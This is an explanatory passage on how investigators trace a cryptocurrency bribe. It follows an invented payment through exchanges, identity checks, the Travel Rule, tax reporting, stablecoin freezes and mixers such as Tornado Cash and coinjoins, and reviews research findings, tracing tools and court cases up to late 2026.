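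Kappos and colleagues used this method to link a withdrawal from an exchange account associated with Roman Sterlingov to a deposit at Bitcoin Fog, which earlier methods could not do. Following a chain backward is riskier because a transaction may combine several coins, and one that looks like the owner's change may be a payment from someone else who uses similar software.

Peel chains can also make two parties look more distant than they are. In the example, the thief paid the recipient of the twentieth payment directly, but that recipient appears to be twenty transfers away from the stolen coin. Chainalysis, quoted by Crowdfund Insider, says the addresses in between are part of the user's original wallet.

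Launderers can create a similar pattern on account-based ledgers by moving most of a balance from address to address. TRM Labs' *US DOJ Announces Largest Ever Seizure of Funds Related to Crypto Scams* reports repeated use of peel chains in the $225 million case. Following the largest outgoing payment makes sense for recovering stolen money, but in a bribery case the worker's $5,000 may be one of the small sums that leave along the way. The investigator would have to examine those side payments too, and many may lead to unidentified addresses.

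### How an exchange scores a deposit

Exchanges cannot investigate every deposit by hand, so they use software to decide which ones a person should look at. Ripple's documentation for its custody software describes a typical arrangement. The system holds an incoming payment while it requests a risk assessment from an analysis firm. Chainalysis returns a risk category, and Elliptic a score from 0 to 10. The system then approves the payment, rejects it or sends it to a person for review, based on thresholds set by the customer.

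These ratings depend largely on the source of the money. Crypto.news defines direct exposure as funds that come straight from a known illicit source, and indirect exposure as funds that pass through one or more other wallets first. Suppose the worker in the invented case deposits 5,000 tokens, all from the payer, and a quarter of the payer's balance came from ransomware. A tool that uses the haircut method would report an indirect exposure of 1,250 tokens, or 25 percent, while one that uses the poison method would report all 5,000.

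A simple blacklist would work less well here. *Direct vs Indirect Exposure in Crypto AML*, a page by BlockSec, which sells screening tools, notes that a blacklist either misses indirect links or raises an alert for every tiny trace.

In 2026, Chainalysis examined the alert settings its customers use. According to Digital Watch's *Financial institutions adopt stricter monitoring than crypto exchanges*, nearly half of the organisations that joined that year had settings that would have ranked among the strictest 10 percent in 2020. But HODL FM reports that thresholds for indirect exposure can be 10 to 20 times higher than those for direct exposure in categories such as ransomware and scams. A platform might flag $10 received directly from ransomware but ignore indirect receipts below $100. Higher thresholds presumably spare compliance staff many alerts about people who had nothing to do with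 the crime.

This difference also affects how exchanges describe their own record. Citing Chainalysis data, Binance said it had cut its direct exposure to illicit flows by at least 96 percent since early 2023. Tracing firms told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) that Binance's claims left out key crime statistics. A fall in direct exposure alone could mean that less illicit money is arriving, or that more of it is passing through other wallets first.

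Published error rates are not enough to judge how useful the alerts are. Lubbertsen and colleagues found a low false positive rate for Chainalysis, but they measured how often addresses were wrongly labelled, not how often alerts were unnecessary. Someone who unknowingly sold a laptop to a scammer could set off an alert even if every label was correct.

Machine learning can extend screening to addresses that nobody has documented, but with less certainty. Chainalysis's Signals data identifies suspected illicit activity from patterns on the ledger. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* includes this suspected activity in its totals for some types of crime, whereas earlier estimates counted only addresses with supporting documentation. Liang and colleagues tested an academic detector that missed about three-quarters of illicit addresses from a later period, so a low score from such a model is weak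 evidence that a payment is innocent.

### When nobody has flagged the payer

Screening depends on whether a payment's source has been flagged, and a bribe may come from a source that hasn't been. If the payer in the invented case bought the 5,000 tokens with ordinary money and nobody has flagged the address, the exposure is zero under every counting rule. Lower thresholds would not help, nor would a better way of dividing mixed funds. The exchange might still notice something odd about the worker's account, but only from information other than the exposure score.

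*An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets* (Aldasoro, Frost and colleagues, 2025), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, proposes giving units or balances of cryptocurrency a compliance score based on their history, which banks and exchanges could check when someone cashes out. This could make stolen money harder to cash out. But the proposal would have the same limitation, because money with a clean history would keep its good score when someone used it for a bribe.

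The score can change as analysts identify more illicit addresses. If police found the payer's address in a ransom note months after the bribe, a deposit that had scored zero could show 100 percent exposure. The exchange would notice the change only if it screened old deposits again or somebody asked about them.

The OKX case shows how late suspicious payments can be recognized. The U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia counted about 263,000 deposits, worth around $3 billion in total, into a network of 144 accounts. About 98 percent of these deposits came between November 2022 and November 2023, the month the Secret Service opened its investigation after a report from Tether and OKX. A similar delay in a bribery case could give the bribed worker months to act before anyone asked about the money.

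Once somebody flags the payer, investigators can look up every address the payer has sent money to, including the worker's. Most of the recipients may be innocent, and the flag itself may be wrong or, as Fröwis and colleagues warn, deliberately misplaced. Investigators would still have to find out which recipients had access to something worth paying for.

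## Exchanges, identity checks and the conversion to cash

Investigators usually learn the name behind an address from a cash-out point, a service where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money or goods. Regulated exchanges must check their customers' identities, a process often called KYC, for "know your customer". *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (Saggese, Segalla and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research which found that 75 percent of Bitcoin transactions involved exchanges or similar services, so an investigator who follows the money for long enough will often reach a company that can name someone.

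### From the account to the bank

In the table, the worker from the invented case deposits 5,000 stablecoin tokens at an exchange and withdraws dollars. The times are for the United States.

| Step | What an investigator can gain | What it depends on | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker opens an account | Name, date of birth, home address, copy of an identity document | The exchange checking properly | Done before the first trade |
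| Exchange assigns a deposit address | A link between that address and one account | The exchange's internal records | Immediate |
| Software raises an alert | A reason to look at the deposit | A flagged source or odd behaviour | Seconds, but a person's review takes longer |
| Exchange files a suspicious activity report | The worker's name, without a subpoena | Staff finding the deposit suspicious | Up to 30 days after they detect it |
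| Police send a subpoena | The power to demand records | An open investigation and the right exchange | Possibly years after the payment |
| Exchange replies | The person behind the deposit address | A valid request and accurate records | Varies with the request and the exchange |
| Worker withdraws to a bank | The bank account and its other income | Records from the exchange and the bank | Usually a few days |

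Exchanges typically ask new customers for a photo of an identity document and often compare it with a live picture of the customer's face. This establishes who opened the account, but someone else may be using it. In June 2025, Spanish police broke up an investment fraud network that had allegedly laundered about €460 million, partly through exchange accounts held under different names, according to FATF. FATF also warns that criminals use deepfakes and invented identities.

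The exchange then assigns the customer a deposit address. On some blockchains, many customers share one address, and the exchange tells them apart by a number attached to each payment. An investigator needs to quote both the address and that number.

Even regulators can find it hard to match a company's books to the public ledger. Saggese and colleagues compared the cryptocurrency holdings of four Austrian providers with their balance sheets and found consistent figures for only two, partly because the researchers lacked complete lists of the companies' addresses.

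If nobody has flagged the payer, the next step, an alert, has to be triggered by the worker's own behaviour. The 24 providers registered in Austria handled about €2 billion in incoming and outgoing transactions in 2022 for around 1.8 million users, or roughly €1,100 each. A $5,000 deposit is well above that average, but the average includes many people who hardly trade, and plenty of ordinary customers presumably move as much. If the exchange asks where the tokens came from, the worker can say they were payment for freelance work, which the exchange would find hard to disprove.

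Exchange staff who remain suspicious must file a report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects such reports and gives police access to them. Most US exchanges count as money services businesses, which under a long-standing rule must report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more within 30 days of detecting the suspicious facts. Police can obtain the report and its supporting documents without a subpoena, so a report is one of the few ways a worker's name could reach the authorities before anyone suspects a bribe. But police do not have to act on it, and confidentiality rules bar the exchange from telling the customer or the worker's employer about it.

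### Asking an exchange for a name

When investigators trace money to an exchange, they can ask who owns the deposit address. In the United States, they usually need only a subpoena, which requires weaker grounds than a search warrant.

In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), agents had identified a cluster of Bitcoin addresses belonging to a website that sold child abuse material. They subpoenaed the exchange Coinbase for information about any customers who had sent money to those addresses. Richard Gratkowski was one of them, and agents obtained a warrant and searched his home. A federal appeals court held that he had no constitutional expectation of privacy in either the public ledger or Coinbase's records of his transactions, so the agents had not needed a warrant to get his name.

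If police in a bribery case had identified the payer's addresses, they could use the same method and ask an exchange for every customer who had received money directly from those addresses. The reply would not include the worker in the invented case, because the tokens passed through the worker's own wallet before reaching the exchange. The police would have to trace that extra transfer and ask the exchange about the deposit address instead.

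Exchanges now answer such requests in large numbers. Coinbase received requests from more than 60 countries in the year to September 2025, according to its *Transparency Report 2025*, and says it must respond to those that are valid under the laws that apply to it. TradeInformer's *Kraken received nearly 8,000 law enforcement data requests in 2025* reports that Kraken, another large exchange, received 7,957 requests from police and regulators in 74 countries, up 16.5 percent in a year. US agencies made 27 percent of the requests. Kraken provided data in response to 51.3 percent of all requests, affecting 13,082 accounts, or about three per answered request.

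The other half were not necessarily refusals, since a request may be invalid or concern an address that doesn't belong to a Kraken customer. An investigator with poor attribution data can easily send a request to the wrong company.

Exchanges can also change how they work with police. PYMNTS's *Binance Law Enforcement Cooperation Policy Frustrates Police* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported in July that Binance had done so, which frustrated police. Police who cannot compel a foreign exchange directly may have to go through the authorities in its home country, which adds time.

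After the worker sells the tokens, the exchange sends the dollars to the worker's bank. The bank sees a $5,000 transfer from a well-known company, much like those other customers receive when they sell investments. It cannot see the cryptocurrency address that paid the worker. But if the worker's salary goes into the same account, the bank knows who the employer is, which the exchange may not. An investigator with both companies' records could in principle connect the payment with a sensitive job, but neither company would normally have a reason to do so itself.

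### The Travel Rule

Banks have long had to send customers' details with their transfers. FATF extended this duty, known as the Travel Rule, to cryptocurrency in 2019. An exchange that sends funds to another must also send information about the sender and recipient, and both exchanges must keep it. If the payer and the worker used different regulated exchanges, each exchange would have both names.

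The US rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more, a limit set in 1995. In 2020, FinCEN proposed lowering it to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad and stating explicitly that the rule covers cryptocurrency. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that FinCEN dropped the plan in November 2026. Some critics had argued that it would burden small institutions and push people sending money home toward services with less oversight. Others wanted the limit raised to match inflation, which would have put it above $6,000 and exempted a $5,000 bribe.

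FinCEN's existing guidance still applies the $3,000 rule to cryptocurrency, even though the agency abandoned the clearer wording.

Since December 30, 2024, European Union Regulation 2023/1113 has required transfers between providers to carry the sender's and recipient's details, whatever the amount. For transfers to or from self-held wallets, whose owners keep their own keys, the provider must collect these details from its customer. Above €1,000, it must also assess whether the customer controls the outside wallet.

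| How 5,000 tokens move | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Payer's exchange to worker's exchange | Both exchanges receive the details | Both exchanges receive the details |
| Payer's exchange to worker's own wallet | Payer's exchange keeps a record, but no second company receives it | Payer's exchange must also ask for the recipient's name and check whether the payer controls the wallet |
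| Payer's own wallet to worker's own wallet | No record under the rule | No record under the rule |
| Worker's own wallet to worker's exchange | Exchange already knows the worker, but no other company sends details | Exchange must also collect the sender's details and check whether the worker controls the wallet |

The hypothetical bribe takes the last two routes in turn. The European check would confirm that the address that received the bribe belongs to the worker, so investigators would not have to infer it. It would not identify the payer, because the rule cannot require anyone to report a payment that involves no provider.

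A separate US proposal from 2020 would have closed part of this gap by requiring banks and exchanges to keep records of, verify and in some cases report their customers' transactions with self-held wallets. FinCEN withdrew it on October 5, 2026, as part of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda (FinCEN, 2026).

Enforcement is also patchy. In FATF's 2026 survey, 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered this part had passed Travel Rule laws, but 55 of those 91 had not yet issued findings or directives or taken other action against providers over the rule. That leaves 36 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's worldwide network that reported enforcing it. The true number may differ, since FATF did not verify the answers and 58 jurisdictions did not respond to the survey. FATF also notes that many of the laws are new and that some authorities may have cases under way.

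### What tax authorities receive

A worker who sells cryptocurrency can also appear in tax records, even if no one finds the sale suspicious. US exchanges send Form 1099-DA to the customer and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). For sales from 2025 onward, the form lists the customer's name and taxpayer number, the asset, the number of units, the date and the proceeds. For sales from 2026 onward, exchanges must also report the purchase price, but only for assets bought in 2026 or later and kept in the same account. If a worker had been bribed in bitcoin from an outside wallet and sold it for $5,000, the form would show the $5,000 in proceeds but probably no purchase price.

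The form leaves out blockchain addresses and does not identify the payer, though exchanges must keep the addresses and transaction identifiers in case the IRS asks for them. Many stablecoin sales do not appear on the form because an exchange can choose to report a customer's sales of qualifying stablecoins as a single yearly total, and it can skip the report if the total is $10,000 or less. The worker's sale of 5,000 tokens could therefore go unreported even if the exchange followed the rules. In 2025, Congress repealed a rule that would have extended reporting to many decentralised trading services, which run on blockchain programs and don't hold customers' money.

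The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, designed the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) so that tax authorities could share information about accounts that one another's residents hold abroad. Crypto exchanges in the first group of countries, which includes the United Kingdom and most of the European Union, began collecting data in 2026 for the authorities to share in 2027. The United States has planned to start sharing in 2029.

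Under the OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), an exchange reports each customer's name, address, date of birth and tax number, along with yearly totals of purchases, sales, and transfers in and out for each cryptocurrency. The exchange separately reports how much the customer sent to wallets that it does not know to belong to another provider. The reports do not list individual payments or identify who sent them. They also leave out certain regulated stablecoins, which fall under the OECD's standard for reporting bank accounts.

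Both systems are slow. The authorities might not learn of a sale made in February 2026 until 2027, and they would see the amount but not the reason for it. In the United States, tax privacy law also limits what the IRS can give police in non-tax cases, and investigators generally need a court order. The reports are more useful once someone is a suspect, because they can show which exchange the person used and therefore where to send a subpoena.

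### How issuers freeze stablecoins

The program behind a major stablecoin usually includes a list of blocked addresses that only the issuer can change. The program rejects any transfer from an address on the list, so the tokens there remain visible on the ledger but their holder cannot move them. Some issuers can also destroy these frozen tokens and create the same number at another address, which lets them return money to victims or hand it to the authorities.

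Issuers freeze tokens to comply with sanctions, court orders or seizure warrants. Some also act on informal police requests under their own terms of service, which can be faster than waiting for a court. A freeze does not identify the owner, and it can stop the bribe from being moved only while the tokens are at the payer's or worker's own address. After the worker sells the tokens, they belong to the exchange, and police would need to ask the exchange to block the worker's account instead.

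Criminal groups take stablecoin issuers' power to freeze funds seriously. FATF describes a Cambodian financial conglomerate that launched its own dollar stablecoin, marketed as immune to freezing, after an issuer froze more than $29 million of its funds. FATF sees a direct connection between the two events. Such a token is less convenient for criminals, because it is worth little unless other people and services accept it.

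The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law on stablecoins, will change the law on freezes when it takes effect on January 18, 2027. According to the official text reproduced by RegAlert (2026), companies may issue stablecoins under the act only if they have the technical ability to comply with any "lawful order" and will do so. The term covers orders from courts and authorised federal agencies to seize, freeze, destroy or block specified tokens. Sellers in the United States may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless that issuer can and will comply with such orders.

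Most of the detailed rules on crime are still to come. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, completed its rule in October. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), the rule covers areas such as reserves, redemption and custody but leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury.

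The main proposal on those subjects is *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), issued jointly in April by FinCEN and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) explains that issuers would need the ability to freeze tokens in the secondary market, where people who are not the issuer's customers transfer tokens to each other. A seizure warrant would count as a lawful order.

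Although issuers must be able to freeze a bribe, they would not have to monitor transfers in the secondary market or file suspicious activity reports on them, according to the law firm Sidley. The law firm Sullivan &amp; Cromwell (2026) adds that the agencies describe the duty to block and freeze as applying mainly to sanctions. So if the payer sent 5,000 tokens to the worker's wallet and neither was under sanctions, the issuer would have no duty to detect the payment. These requirements would not begin until 12 months after the final rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). The duty to obey lawful orders comes from the act itself, so it could apply sooner.

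Another proposal would require stablecoin issuers to identify only their direct customers, Sanneh (2026) reported in June in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*. The agencies had considered checks on everyone who holds a token but provisionally rejected them as unfeasible. In August, the Treasury proposed extending liability under the act to exchanges, but the proposal raised new questions about stablecoins issued abroad, according to Sanneh (2026) in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*.

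### Where identity checks do not reach

In their position paper *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) identify conversion points and custodial wallets as the places where authorities can sometimes exert control. They add that some services enforce identity checks poorly and that some countries barely regulate them.

Some swap services exchange one cryptocurrency for another without asking the customer to open an account. Peter Williams, a defence contractor executive who sold stolen hacking tools for cryptocurrency, used a swap service. Some of these services are companies, which may at least have server logs or email addresses. Others are programs on a blockchain, known as decentralised finance, with no obvious operator to subpoena. Of 142 jurisdictions that answered FATF's questions about decentralised finance, 132 had not identified any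 in their territory that qualified for regulation, and only two had licensed or registered one. A swap leaves a bribed worker with another cryptocurrency, so the worker's name may still enter the record when they convert it to dollars.

Informal brokers take a customer's tokens and pay out cash or make a bank transfer, sometimes with little or no identity check. An investigator who identifies a broker's address can see that tokens arrived but may need the broker's phone, messages or cooperation to learn who received the cash.

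FATF reports that the Cambodian conglomerate laundered at least $4 billion for scam networks and underground bankers between August 2021 and January 2025, which gives some idea of how much money a single intermediary can handle. That is about $1.1 billion a year, or more than 2 percent of Chainalysis's revised estimate for all illicit addresses in 2023, although the two figures count different things. The $4 billion figure does not show how much illicit money informal brokers handle in total, and it is even less useful for estimating bribes.

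Exchanges in weakly supervised countries may serve customers anywhere. FATF found that about a third of jurisdictions with registration rules require some offshore providers to register. Others may have no direct authority over an exchange that their residents use. Some offshore exchanges also trade through accounts at licensed ones, and FATF has seen some pose as ordinary retail customers to get these accounts. If the worker used such a service, a subpoena to the licensed exchange might produce the name of the offshore company or a front person, but investigators would still need the offshore company's customer records.

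Regulators sometimes respond by blocking such companies' access to local banks or removing their apps from app stores. These measures can make a service harder to use, but they do not provide customer names that the service never collected. If supervisors do not cooperate directly, investigators can try the networks through which national financial intelligence agencies share information.

The worker could also keep or spend the tokens without exchanging them for dollars. Marino and Juels expect the growing use of stablecoins to reduce the need to cash out through exchanges. FATF calls payments between self-held wallets a structural gap because no regulated company is responsible for reporting them. In its survey, 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated such payments as high risk, but these ratings don't measure how much illicit money moves this way. Only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect and assess data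 on the market. FATF tried to measure the market earlier, but different companies' figures disagreed too much to give a definitive total.

A purchase can still help identify the worker. A shop may have a delivery address, and the company behind a cryptocurrency payment card will usually have checked the cardholder's identity. But an investigator first has to recognise that the cryptocurrency address that received the worker's tokens belongs to a shop or card company, and small merchants are less likely than big exchanges to appear in an analysis firm's data.

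## Mixers and coinjoins

An investigator who traces the worker's money backward may find that it came from a mixer, a service or contract that pools many users' funds so that deposits and withdrawals are hard to match. Each transfer made after the mixer leads back to one address, but the withdrawal from the mixer could have come from anyone who had deposited by then, so the investigator needs other evidence to identify the payer.

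### Three designs and what they leave behind

A custodial mixer takes custody of a customer's bitcoin and later pays out different coins, minus a fee, to an address the customer has chosen. The ledger shows the deposits and payouts but not which ones match, though the operator can match them and may keep records. *Central Bank Digital Currencies* (2026) notes that this access is useful for auditing. It is also useful to police who seize the server, as they did with BestMixer. The ledger can also expose the operator many years later. Kappos and colleagues point out that the case against Roman Sterlingov drew on Bitcoin transactions from as early as 2011, a decade before his arrest.

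Participants in a coinjoin keep control of their funds. For example, five people might each contribute a coin of 0.05 bitcoin to one transaction, which creates five new coins of 0.05 bitcoin at five new addresses. Each person signs only if the transaction includes their own new address. Anyone can see all ten addresses, but each new coin could belong to any of the five people.

*Analysis of input-output mappings in coinjoin transactions with arbitrary values* (Gavenda, Svenda and colleagues, 2025) explains how real coinjoins vary. Whirlpool, a feature of the Samourai Wallet program, followed the simple pattern above, typically with five or eight coins. Chinese intelligence officers used another program, Wasabi, when paying a supposed recruit. Its current version allows many different amounts in one transaction, often with hundreds of coins going in and out. A central coordinator arranges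 these transactions without learning who owns what. In JoinMarket, one user pays others to take part and knows which incoming coins match which outgoing ones, so police who seized that user's computer might recover the complete matching.

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum and other blockchains, with no operator who holds the funds. Each pool accepts only one amount, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's own currency), so the amount doesn't distinguish one user from another. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, describe how it works:

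1. The depositor's software picks a random secret and computes a "commitment" from it, a number that does not give the secret away.
2. The depositor sends 1 ether and the commitment to the pool, which adds the commitment to a public list.
3. To withdraw, the software produces a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that a claim is true. The claim here is that the user knows the secret behind one of the commitments on the list.
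4. The pool checks the proof and pays 1 ether to the address the user has specified.

The ledger shows who deposited, which address received the withdrawal, and when, but not which commitment the proof was about. A third party called a relayer often submits the withdrawal for a fee, but doesn't learn which commitment it was either. Police therefore have no central list matching deposits to withdrawals that they could seize. But if they find the secret on a suspect's device, they can recompute the commitment and identify the deposit with certainty.

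Relayers and the people who run the network's computers may also know which internet connections people used, according to *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues, 2026).

### How evidence narrows the candidates

The anonymity set is the group of deposits that could have funded a given withdrawal. Suppose the worker's payment came out of a pool that had received 1,000 deposits by then, each from a different person. With no other evidence, an investigator would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the payer's deposit. Now suppose messages on the worker's phone show that the worker and the payer agreed on the bribe on a Monday, and the money arrived that Thursday. If only 40 of the deposits were made between those days, the chance rises to 1 in 40.

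That figure assumes the payer deposited the money after the agreement. If the investigator is only 80 percent sure of this, each of the 40 deposits has a 1 in 50 chance of being the right one, and each of the other 960 has a 1 in 4,800 chance.

A second payment can help much more. Suppose the worker is paid again from the same pool, and 50 of the same 1,000 people made deposits that fit the timing. If one person made both payments, that person should be in both groups. About two of the 39 uninvolved people in the first group of 40 would also be in the second group by chance, leaving roughly three candidates. A third payment would probably rule out the remaining uninvolved people.

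This method, known as an intersection attack, depends on recognising that separate deposits came from the same person. Gavenda and colleagues note that the published version for coinjoins assumes the analyst has clustered the incoming coins perfectly, which analysts cannot count on. Heavy users of the pool can also appear in every group because they deposit so often.

Researchers often measure anonymity in bits. Each bit lost halves the number of equally likely candidates, so a drop from 1,000 candidates to 40 is a loss of about 4.6 bits.

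### Matching deposits and withdrawals

Cristodaro and colleagues examined about 416,000 Tornado Cash withdrawals on Ethereum, Polygon and BNB Smart Chain up to August 2024. They looked for addresses that had both deposited and withdrawn, and for direct transfers between a depositing address and a withdrawing one. These two methods linked 5.1 to 12.6 percent of withdrawals to deposits, depending on the blockchain.

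They then paired each remaining deposit with the earliest withdrawal in the blocks that followed. This raised the total to 34.7 percent on Ethereum and Polygon and 21.1 percent on BNB Smart Chain, but the paper calls the timing rule speculative. In a busy pool, somebody will usually make a withdrawal soon after any deposit, whether or not the two are connected. The paper's abstract cites statistical tests to support these matches, but the test it describes compares direct transfers with transfers between random addresses, so it does not test the timing rule. The lower range from before this step is therefore a better guide to what an investigator could defend in court.

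Huseynov and colleagues studied Railgun, another pool on Ethereum. It accepts any amount and lets users pay one another inside the pool, where outsiders can't see the sums. The researchers linked 17.65 percent of 47,596 withdrawals to a single depositor. Besides the two rules above, they checked whether a depositor's address had submitted the withdrawal and paid the network fee, and whether deposits added up to the amount withdrawn. For example, deposits of 1.2 and 0.7 ether might explain a later withdrawal of 1.9.

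Several combinations of deposits often match the same withdrawal. When the researchers compared amounts to within a hundred-thousandth of an ether over 30 days, the median withdrawal lost 3.42 bits of anonymity, enough to reduce 1,000 candidates to about 93. Only 85 withdrawals matched exactly one combination of deposits.

People who steal cryptocurrency leave far fewer of these clues. *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 cases from 2020 to 2025 in which attackers put about $1.1 billion through Tornado Cash or Railgun. The table compares how often the same rules worked in the three studies. The first two columns of figures give shares of withdrawals, and the last gives shares of the addresses involved in laundering.

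| What the analyst looks for | Tornado Cash on Ethereum, by pool | Railgun | Known laundering cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One address deposits and withdraws | 4–13% | 6.10% | 1.48% |
| A direct transfer between a depositor and a recipient | 2–12% | 8.98% | 1.27% |
| A depositor's address submits the withdrawal | Not tested | 2.20% | 0.64% |
| Deposits add up to the withdrawal | Not tested | 4.41% | Not tested |

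None of the rules that Fu and colleagues tested applied in more than four of the 27 cases. Railgun's address-reuse figure is also inflated, because about a quarter of the withdrawals counted were refunds that Railgun forced back to the original address after flagging the deposit.

The rules have a further weakness in bribery cases because they are designed to detect people moving their own money. Address reuse can produce a false match when a user withdraws to someone else's address, although Huseynov and colleagues say that it cannot produce false positives by definition. If the payer sent the bribe from the pool straight to an address the worker had once used for a deposit, the address-reuse rule would match the bribe to the worker's deposit instead of the payer's.

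### Starting from the crime instead

An investigator who knows some of the addresses in a case can use them to pick out likely withdrawals. *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum* (2026) keeps a withdrawal as a candidate if the recipient is one of those addresses, has dealt with one before, or soon sends money to one. These candidates are leads for further work. Researchers have also trained machine-learning models to link accounts across Tornado Cash. However, *Tracing Your Account* (2026) says that solutions are still scarce and that sparse data about the links between accounts limits what such models can learn.

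Fu and colleagues' program, MixGuard, looks at how money moves before and after the mixer instead of trying to pair deposits with withdrawals. It flags transactions that resemble known laundering and groups those that seem to belong to the same case. In tests on cases not used in training, almost 96 percent of the transactions it flagged were laundering, and the ten best groups for each case contained about 96 percent of that case's transactions on average. In data from January 2026, it found four incidents involving more than $15 million, which the researchers confirmed and reported to Tornado Cash and the blockchain website Etherscan.

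This is probably the most useful recent advance for investigating large thefts, but I would not expect it to transfer to bribes.

The smallest case in the study involved $145,200 and 26 mixer transactions, and every case began with a reported theft. A single $5,000 payment would give the program very little to group. Laundering also made up nearly a third of the transactions in the full dataset, so the share of false alarms would presumably be higher in ordinary traffic.

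### What coinjoin users give away afterward

The common-input heuristic fails inside a coinjoin, but it can work on users' later payments. If someone spends two coins from coinjoins in one ordinary payment, the analyst can infer that both belong to the same person. This also slightly reduces the other participants' anonymity, because fewer unexplained coins remain that could be theirs.

Gavenda and colleagues searched the Bitcoin ledger up to April 2025 for such payments. They estimate that anonymity sets shrank by 30 to 50 percent for Whirlpool, about 25 to 40 percent for the first version of Wasabi until early 2023, and usually less than 20 percent for the second version. The largest loss usually came within a day of the coinjoin, and almost none came after a year. These are upper estimates, because knowing that two coins have the same owner doesn't reveal who the owner is.

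The researchers also wrote a program to list every way of dividing a coinjoin's coins among users that fits the amounts and fees. In 220 small simulated Wasabi transactions, the list always included the true division. But the list grew exponentially with transaction size, and completing it would be infeasible for a typical real transaction. The researchers completed it for five unusually small real ones.

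Outside information makes a coinjoin easier to trace. If police know which coins one participant put in and took out, they can exclude those coins and have fewer left to match. Knowing only what a suspect put in can also help. When Gavenda and colleagues simulated how Wasabi chooses the amounts a user gets back, they reproduced the exact amounts on the first try for 29 percent of wallets. An investigator would then know which amounts to look for, although other participants might have received the same ones.

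### Mixer use as a warning sign

Detecting that someone used a mixer is much easier than working out whose money came out. Tornado Cash's official documentation lists the addresses of its pools. Coinjoins have a recognisable structure, and Gavenda and colleagues' detection software matched independent records perfectly for Whirlpool and almost perfectly for Wasabi.

Screening tools commonly treat mixers as a separate risk category. If the worker deposited money that had come straight from a pool, an exchange's software could report 100 percent direct exposure to a mixer, even with no information about the payer. In the original version of the invented case, the payer's unflagged address produced a score of zero. The mixed payment is therefore harder to trace but more likely to lead someone at the exchange to ask the worker about its source.

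The same alert affects innocent people. Fu and colleagues compared their laundering cases with other mixer activity on the same days. Of the 15,065 deposits, 9,716, or 64 percent, had no known connection to the cases. Some of those may have come from undocumented crimes. But the sample covers only days when known launderers were active, so the innocent share may well be higher on other days. An exchange that treated every mixer user as a criminal would often be wrong, and honest customers might face delays, questions or closed accounts.

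These customers can have good reasons for using a mixer. A shop that takes a card payment doesn't learn the customer's balance or what else they have bought. On a public blockchain, the shop can look up the history of the address that paid, and the customer can look up the shop's. Huseynov and colleagues argue that cryptocurrencies need to restore this basic privacy to work as everyday money. As of May 2026, none of the ten largest cryptocurrencies offered it as a central, default feature.

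The privacy that a mixer or coinjoin provides also depends on other people using it. If honest users leave because exchanges keep flagging them, the remaining users have fewer people to hide among, and a larger share of them are criminals. That might help an investigator search the pool, but it would also cast more suspicion on the honest users who stayed.

Some tools try to let honest users show that their money is legitimate. Tornado Cash users can generate an optional report that links their own deposit and withdrawal, and show it to an exchange. A proposed design called Privacy Pools would let users prove that their money did not come from a list of known bad deposits, without revealing which deposit was theirs. Railgun already does something similar by checking deposits against blocklists, and users can withdraw a flagged deposit only to the address it came from.

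These checks miss anything the lists omit. Fu and colleagues looked up 37 addresses that launderers had used for Railgun deposits and found that 28 had no flagged deposits. In some cases, Railgun had flagged an address's later deposits but not its earlier ones. As with exposure scores, a bribe from an unflagged payer would pass these checks.

### The law in late 2026

US courts have had little difficulty with custodial mixers, because the operator takes customers' money and sends it on. When the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Sterlingov's conviction, it also found that the government had adequately tied his conduct to that city, according to Law360. That finding matters for online services whose operators may live anywhere.

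The law has been harder to apply to software that runs without an operator. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash's contract addresses, which effectively barred Americans from using them. Usage fell sharply, and some companies and network operators began refusing related transactions. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because contracts that nobody can change or control are not property that it can block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but laundering criminal proceeds through Tornado Cash is still a crime.

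The court's decision did not settle whether developers are responsible for what users do. In August 2025, a jury convicted Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and violate sanctions, so prosecutors could retry those. Samourai Wallet's developers, Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill, had pleaded guilty a week earlier to conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In November 2025, a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four.

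Both cases raised the question of whether someone can transmit money without holding it. Developers and their supporters say that developers only publish software and cannot control the funds. Prosecutors answered that these men ran and profited from services they knew criminals were using. Two weeks after Storm's verdict, a senior Justice Department official said the department would not approve new charges of this kind over software that was truly decentralised and gave no third party control of users' assets. A later administration could reverse this prosecution policy.

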